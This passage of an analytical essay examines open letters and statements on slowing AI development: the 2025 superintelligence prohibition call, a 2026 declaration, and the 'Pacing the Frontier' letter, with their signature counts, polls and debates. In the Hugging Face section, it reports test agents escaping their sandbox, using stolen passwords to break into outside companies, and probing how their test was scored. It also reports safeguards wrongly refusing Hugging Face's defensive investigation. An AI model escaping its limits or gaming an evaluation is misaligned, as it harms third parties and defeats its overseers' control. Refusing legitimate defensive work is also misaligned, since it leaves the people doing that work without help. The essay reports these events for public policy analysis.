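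Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar criticism of the limits in a July letter to AI companies (Senator Warren's office, 2026). She wrote that the department appeared free to use the technology in harmful ways as long as it could plausibly argue that it was not breaking the law. If she was right, the employees had failed to get the limits they wanted.

Employees may have had more influence on the department. On 9 March, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the supply-chain label. The *New York Times*, in a passage Turner quotes, reported that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that Google had dropped Project Maven, a military contract, after staff protests in 2018. Their reluctance may have delayed Google's agreement but did not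 prevent it.

### A statement that never appeared

Turner also tried to get a statement from leading scientists that week. On 25 February, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, he asked Bengio and Russell to speak out. Bengio's office declined. Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, told the audience that the association would probably poll its members on whether to take a position supporting Anthropic.

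The association never held the poll or published a statement. Its interim director told Turner that it would have to wait until after the Friday deadline, and later gave other reasons for not acting, including that Anthropic had already stood firm. Turner found this unconvincing because Google did not sign its contract until two months later. His essay gives only his side of several private conversations, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions.

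If his account is right, a clear grievance, a deadline and willing organisers were not enough to produce a statement by famous scientists. Two days may have been too short. Neither count includes failed attempts like this one, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a likely trigger produces no statement.

### The personal costs

The people who most clearly made personal sacrifices did more than sign letters. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal with the defence department. Turner left Google after it signed its contract. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his essay.

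In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and warned that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI did not accuse them of signing anything, but the dismissals could still make other employees more cautious about signing letters.

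Anonymity reduces the risk to signers, but it also makes a list less useful for recruiting more of them. Someone waiting for 100 colleagues to sign can still count verified anonymous signatures, but someone waiting for a particular senior researcher cannot tell whether that person has signed.

Employees can also agree with one another long before outsiders hear about it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that employees of several AI companies were organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners. More than 1,000 employees had signed a letter that July asking for tools to slow AI development.

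## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a more lasting demand on 22 October 2025 than it had in the pause letter. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They wanted it to stay in force until there was:

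1. a broad consensus among scientists that it would be "done safely and controllably", and
2. "strong public buy-in".

The statement is 30 words long. In a preamble, the signatories noted that many leading AI companies hoped to build superintelligence within a decade, and listed fears ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. They set no start date and no technical threshold, such as the pause letter's reference to GPT-4. Under the proposed prohibition, companies could keep selling ordinary AI tools.

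The prohibition's practical effect would depend on how close superintelligence is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement after refusing to sign the pause letter, pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest critics expected no superintelligence for years. If they are right, he argued, a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect anyone until then.

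### A coalition without the companies

Only three of the first ten signatories listed on the statement's website were AI scientists: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Two were businessmen, Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. The other five came from politics, the media and the armed forces, and included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. FLI's first letter, in 2015, had listed specialists before celebrities.

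FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), also names the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It counts Beatrice Fihn among five Nobel laureates, though the 2017 peace prize went to the campaign against nuclear weapons that she led rather than to her.

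O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, describes FLI's inclusion of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while the Trump White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told O'Brien that he had also written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers. He did not expect them to sign, and none did. He said that he sympathised with them, because competition made them feel they had to keep going, and that he hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

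Few of their employees signed either. TIME found one current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, among the signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) counted two current employees, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. By the end of the month, FLI also reported signatures from researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, but did not say how many. By comparison, more than 50 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

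### What the stronger demand cost

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | No superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Consequence for companies | Their next models would have to wait | None | They would have to suspend a long-term goal |
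| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed | None signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

The executives had a clear reason not to sign. In 2023 they could express concern without agreeing to do anything. By 2025, according to TIME, Sam Altman was describing OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company", so by signing he would have endorsed a ban on his own company's stated purpose.

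It is less clear that the stronger demand won over the wider public. FLI kept the text minimal to attract a diverse group, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had done with its extinction statement, but it put far more effort than CAIS into recruiting people outside science. Some of them also had grievances that had little to do with superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies". If FLI had recruited as hard for a milder statement, it might have attracted many of the same people, but they would have had less to campaign for.

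### From 700 names to 134,000

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on launch day. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025) and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000. The list was probably growing at the time. Later totals come mostly from the Future of Life Institute itself, including its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which gives the total as "almost" 65,000 in the text despite the "over" in its title.

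| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | 700 to just over 1,000 |
| 22 October, early evening | over 15,000 |
| Later in October, when Mowshowitz wrote | 32,214 |
| End of October | about 65,000 |
| Undated copy of the statement's page | 71,390 |
| Latest figure on FLI's website | 134,015 |

The statement passed the pause letter's signature total within days. But the 71,390 signatures include 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group, and FLI does not show how many of the names added since then came from similar sources. The launch signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, which is enough to put the statement in the narrow count.

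### What the opinion poll asked

FLI published a poll alongside the statement to show that the public agreed with it. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October for the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It said proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". It also said many AI researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, a claim that may have alarmed some respondents.

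Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of respondents said such AI should never be developed, and 34 percent said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. FLI publicised the combined figure of 64 percent. Another 16 percent wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16 percent fell in between. Transformer discloses that FLI funds its publisher.

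Tegmark summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100. His 95 percent therefore includes undecided people and the roughly 11 percent who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) similarly treats the 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo, although companies were already developing AI through what could fairly be called normal business processes.

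The 64 percent is better evidence, but the answers did not mention scientific consensus or public buy-in, so Bryson Gillette did not test the statement itself. Some respondents also agreed with conflicting proposals. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

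FLI also stressed that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with high scores on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who had heard about the dangers therefore scored higher, which partly explains the result.

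### Why October 2025?

FLI explained why it was acting but did not name an event that prompted the statement. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told TIME that "time is running out" because superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. According to the launch release, which was less urgent in tone, leading experts expected it in less than ten years. Either forecast could justify a campaign in almost any month.

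The companies' ambitions explain the statement's subject better than its timing. Meta and OpenAI had both been saying for months that they intended to build superhuman AI, and FLI did not single out any one announcement.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, had come out on 16 September. It probably made the subject more familiar to the people FLI approached, and Soares signed the statement, although he would have written a different one. But polling began only 13 days after the book came out, and FLI had been campaigning on the subject before that. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) had already warned about superintelligence and complained that people were ignoring the risk even though the heads of three leading laboratories had acknowledged it in 2023.

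Two political events are no better at explaining the statement's timing. Other organisers had launched the Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations a month earlier, but FLI did not connect its statement with that meeting. According to Transformer, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in the week before FLI launched its statement. Bryson Gillette had already finished its interviews by then.

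FLI's own planning best explains the statement's date. FLI had arranged the poll at least three weeks earlier and published the results two or three days before the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped 4:01 a.m. UTC, one minute past midnight in Washington, which suggests an embargo. No single trigger accounts for the date, so someone watching only for new models, accidents or summits would have had little warning.

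A list of related letters on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website dates the statement 22 September, the day of the Red Lines call. Like the dates FLI lists for its early letters, this is not the launch date. But if FLI created the statement's page that day, preparations began before the polling did.

### Vague terms, enforcement and China

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House until that summer, thought people could sign the statement only because FLI had left out how the prohibition would work. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", since enforcing it would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

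Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to implement. Ball had the stronger argument on enforcement, because an inspector can recognise a child in a factory, but there is no agreed test for whether a training run will produce superintelligence. Tegmark's example still shows that people can reasonably demand a rule before working out its details.

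The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds, saying that people could first establish that they shared a goal and then design policies to reach it. FLI likewise wrote in the preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence. CAIS had also used the term "common knowledge" in 2023. Aguirre told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to say so, and that regulation would have to follow.

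Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence permanently. He objected to the condition about safety because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed FLI added the condition as a compromise for people like Ball.

The signatories left important terms open. The preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the launch release says "most" tasks, which could cover much less capable systems. FLI did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as strong. Russell signed the call for a prohibition but wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

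Competition with China is a harder problem. Hinton had rejected the pause letter because he expected the research to continue there, and the same objection applies at least as strongly to a prohibition with no end date. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, replied that neither country wins by building something it cannot control. He also noted that President Xi had asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command. This shows that the two governments can agree about AI, but they would give up much less by keeping it away from nuclear weapons than by forgoing superintelligence, which each hopes to build first.

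### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026

FLI next recruited organisations, and went back to its older method of holding a conference first and publishing a statement afterwards. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that about 90 political, religious and community leaders went to a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there. It dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives 26–28 January. FLI released the declaration on 4 March, five weeks later.

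The participants started with a preamble that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had written, according to its page for the meeting, *Keep The Future Human* (2026). AI Productivity describes the New Orleans meeting as the last of several drafting sessions, held to ratify the text. The prohibition on superintelligence is now one of many demands in the declaration, which also covers human control, concentration of power, children and families, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility.

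This wider agenda gave organisations more reasons to join. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America all endorsed it. *New Poll* (2026), a Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey of 1,004 likely voters taken on 19 and 20 February, also suggests that the agenda's other principles appeal to more people than prohibition does. Asked about prohibiting superintelligence in wording close to that of the 2025 statement, 69 percent agreed and 9 percent disagreed. That was the lowest agreement for any individual principle FLI reported, while 77 percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.

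AI Productivity counted more than 200 organisations, but the number means little by itself. FLI's list includes a sports photography website, an entry that reads only "Self", and several duplicate names. A large union's endorsement carries more political weight than a professor's, though its members may not share their leaders' concerns. Some organisations had reservations, as individual signatories often do. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

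The declaration counts as a joint statement because the organisations made demands of AI companies and governments. It also belongs in the narrow count because Bengio endorsed it at launch.

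## The July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, is a letter to the US government about slowing AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies. No head of a frontier AI company had signed the earlier pause letter or the call to prohibit superintelligence.

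### What the signatories requested

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist.

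Some news reports missed the distinction between slowing AI development and preparing to slow it. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

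The letter does not list the tools. In a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, suggested three kinds of work that the signatories probably had in mind. Somebody would have to design a treaty that both the United States and China would want to sign, American and Chinese officials would have to discuss it, and engineers would have to build ways to check that each side complied. For example, if a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, each country would need to know that the other was not secretly carrying one out. Inspectors do similar work under the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

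### How the wording attracted executives

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing signatories. He pointed out that the drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop". They also left out how bad the worst outcomes might be, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of the danger.

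The comments that signatories left on the letter's website show how much disagreement this wording covered:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.
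- David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Micah Carroll, another OpenAI employee, thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent.

Dean Ball, who by July 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed *Pacing the Frontier* even though he had criticised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. In August he added, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

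The drafters also wrote for a White House that disliked AI regulation. They described their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which Mowshowitz read as a pitch to the administration. The administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models case by case. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

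OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which did not require either company to change its plans. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill the day after the launch that his company had also helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He called the letter "very important", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, but his name was not on it at launch.

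Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had really organised it and used the non-profits as a front, partly to avoid trouble with competition law. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave this theory a 30 percent chance. Altman's remark makes it somewhat more plausible, but a company can edit a letter it didn't start.

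*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile article in a Stanford student newspaper, focuses on the non-profits. It links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. The evidence for Hedley is solid, since he spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked for a foundation that its donors supported. The case against Adler rests partly on his donation to a political committee that Anthropic also indirectly funds. These ties help explain who organised the letter, but not why more than a thousand people with well-paid jobs signed it.

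Unlike employees who signed earlier letters, those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were not challenging their managers. An OpenAI employee who backed California's SB 1047 publicly contradicted the company, but one who signed this letter agreed with its official position. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of personal courage, though still good evidence of what people inside the companies were willing to say.

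### Counting the signatures

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July, launch day | 1,134 | akrolsmir |
| Undated copy of the letter's website | 1,171 | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 29 July | 1,224 | Mowshowitz |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison |

The launch figure comes from *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list that day. It contains 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and 18 from smaller laboratories and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Of all those listed, 267 were anonymous, just under a quarter, compared with about half of those who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. The August total comes from *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), which also names Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, as a signatory.

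Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles are self-reported and Trask counted signatures by searching the website for each company's name, which could also match comments that mention the company. The Google figure is the least reliable because its staff total appears to cover only DeepMind, while many signatories gave their employer simply as Google and at least one worked for Google Cloud. The share would be about 0.1 percent if the total were the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company.

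Senior people signed at a far higher rate. Alexander counted among the signatories five of Anthropic's seven co-founders, one of DeepMind's three, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines. The signature of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would be enough to include the letter in the narrow count.

Amodei's name was missing when Alexander first looked at the list and appeared later the same day. Alexander guessed that Amodei had waited to avoid pressuring his staff, or that the organisers had kept him out of it until publication. Either would make sense, because it is hard to tell what employees think when they sign below their chief executive's name.

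Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign at launch, and their companies did not endorse the letter. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, did sign, and on the same day Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### The Hugging Face breach

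One week before the letter came out, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger research model. According to Nolan, the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen passwords and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

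Nolan wrote that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused training. On the day the letter launched, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", which closely matches the letter's wording.

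| Date (2026) | Event | Days before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes its paper on recursive self-improvement | 54 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role in the breach | 7 |
| 23 July | Representative Ted Lieu introduces an "AI Kill Switch" bill, citing the breach | 5 |
| 24 July | Date of the open-weights letter | 4 |
| 27 July | Nvidia launches its Open Secure AI Alliance | 1 |
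| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* comes out | 0 |

The organisers seem to have started work on the letter before the breach, which is the obvious candidate for its trigger. They would otherwise have had only a week to agree on a text, consult OpenAI about it and recruit more than a thousand employees of competing companies.

The idea was older than the July letter. In its June paper, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its own codebase, and it became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing. Nolan summarized the paper as saying that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace the acceleration, which is nearly the same as the letter's central sentence. The signatories did not mention Hugging Face in the letter, nor do most of the 70 comments on the launch-day list.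 The comments are mainly about speed, competition and automated research.

Still, a week might have been enough to organise the letter. Lieu had a bill ready two days after the disclosure. In February, outsiders published "We Will Not Be Divided" and had more than 360 verified signatures from Google and OpenAI staff by the next day. Wang calls *Pacing the Frontier* the first mass advocacy "orchestrated in the aftermath" of the breach, but gives no date for the first draft, and there is none in the letter.

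Drafting probably began before 21 July, though this is unproven. Anthropic's June paper most likely supplied the idea, and the breach made people more willing to sign and journalists more interested. If so, the breach affected how many people signed more than whether the letter was written. A forecaster who treats the breach as the sole cause would overestimate how often an accident alone produces a statement.

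### The open-weights letter

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, technology companies published a letter with nearly the opposite aim. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft led the effort. Willison counts 235 supporting companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, and The Next Web also lists Meta.

The companies argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They wanted outside researchers to be able to examine models and fix their weaknesses. Willison thinks they wrote the letter to discourage the US government from restricting open models over safety concerns.

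The breach helped their case because the safeguards on leading American models misclassified Hugging Face's requests as hacking when it tried to investigate the attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, instead. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch its alliance of more than 40 organisations, which promised to develop and share open security tools (Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*). Alexander points out that GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack or identify the attacker, and only helped to analyse the records afterwards.

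OpenAI signed the open-weights letter late and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within days of it. The two positions are compatible, since a company can support open models now and still want a way to slow the most advanced research later. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. It replied that it had never advocated banning open-weights models, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

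Neither count includes the open-weights letter, because its signatories were companies. It came from a separate coalition with its own interests, so it is not further evidence of the alarm that prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, although both appeared in the same week.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

The signatories argued that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Sundar Pichai of Google had made the same argument about the pause letter in 2023.

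Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Hashim describes something more hopeful, in which each company is willing to stop if all the others are. Game theorists call that an assurance game. The difference matters for which tools would help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company scores the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
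|---|---|---|
| Everyone slows down | 3 | 4 |
| The others slow down and this company races | 4 | 3 |
| Everyone races | 2 | 2 |
| This company slows down and the others race | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the others slow down, and assume that otherwise they all race.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing down is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so only penalties or rewards from outside can change the company's choice.
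- In the assurance game, slowing down is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better as soon as *p* is above one half, so the company only needs enough confidence in the others.

That confidence is harder to reach with more competitors. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and the company races. If reliable inspections raise each rival's chance to 90 percent, the chance that all four do rises to about 66 percent, and the company slows down even though nobody's preferences have changed.

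John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In an assurance game, common knowledge could do much to bring about coordination. But we cannot tell from the letter which game the companies are in, because a company that secretly hoped to race while its rivals slowed down would have been just as willing to endorse it.

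### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a reasonable thing to say to Amodei, but it is unfair to most of the signatories, who could resign but could not stop the work.

Alexander thinks a company that stopped on its own would achieve little. He guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 percent, because its researchers would find other jobs and its suppliers would rent their computers to someone else. The company would also lose its influence over what happened next. Even if his figure is off, the basic argument is sound as long as several companies are close to the frontier.

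Companies can still take smaller steps alone. OpenAI paused training after the breach and stayed in business. Alexander lists other things a company could do without leaving the race, such as formally promising to pause if all its competitors do, or paying a team to work out how a joint slowdown would operate. Protesters had recently marched on the companies' offices to demand that promise. *Pacing the Frontier* asked nothing of its signatories' employers, though Schulman wrote in his comment that he wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Sinofsky's objection is strongest here. It shows how little the companies had to offer in return for their demand, though it doesn't refute the case for coordination.

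The companies do have one good reason to involve the government. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may break competition law, and signatories at both Google and OpenAI mentioned this obstacle. Critics also repeated the charge that large companies wanted rules to keep out smaller rivals. That charge fits the letter's request for research and diplomacy less well than it fitted Altman's earlier support for licences.

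### Would China wait?

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. This is a strong objection to a purely American slowdown, but it largely restates the signatories' premise. They had asked for an international effort because they expected no country to slow down alone.

Such an effort may fail because no authority can make both the United States and China obey one rule, the way a government can with companies in its own country. Each would worry that the other was cheating. The signatories were also divided on whether it could succeed. Michael Thiessen of Google believed that China wanted to cooperate on safety, while Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared that rivalry would push both countries to take terrible risks. Ball thought that an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with.

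The Trump administration was another obstacle because it had argued that international rules would hold the United States back against China. One reader of Mowshowitz's post therefore expected the letter to fail. He wrote that employee letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded Altman's return. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed. He found public statements like this one and a separate appeal by economists very useful because they give officials political cover to act.

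After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Hashim thought the signatories wanted talks like these, among other things, but he had expected them to begin in September anyway, so the letter deserves little credit.

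### Was the letter too mild?

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the letter clause by clause and found most of it too soft. The signatories began by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares said that experts were really arguing about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it.

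He also thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous. The public would think of models escaping from tests, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. The signatories hoped to gain time for better security and oversight, but he thought these would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

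Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. The comments support him. Hadfield, Sawyer and Moore would have had obvious reasons to refuse Soares's sentence, and OpenAI would have found it harder to endorse. The 2025 call for a prohibition, which Soares signed, attracted only a handful of employees at the leading companies.

Soares's criticism is most useful as a warning to anyone who cites the letter. The letter shows that more than a thousand insiders wanted a way to slow AI down, but not how many of them expect a catastrophe or would support a slowdown if one were possible tomorrow. Soares still welcomed the letter as progress, particularly its frankness about automated research.

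### Amodei's essay and the September paper

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

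Amodei's rivals answered quickly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right". But three days after the essay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

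The exchange partly answers Sinofsky. Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted a burden that their employees had not asked for in July, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller one than halting research. Zuckerberg's reply shows why the other two steps are harder, because a company that prefers to decide for itself when to delay a model can make the others unwilling to coordinate. The essay is in neither count because one person wrote it.

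On 28 September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration caused by recursive self-improvement. Exame, apparently describing the same paper in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), reported that it had more than 20 authors. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations pointed to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

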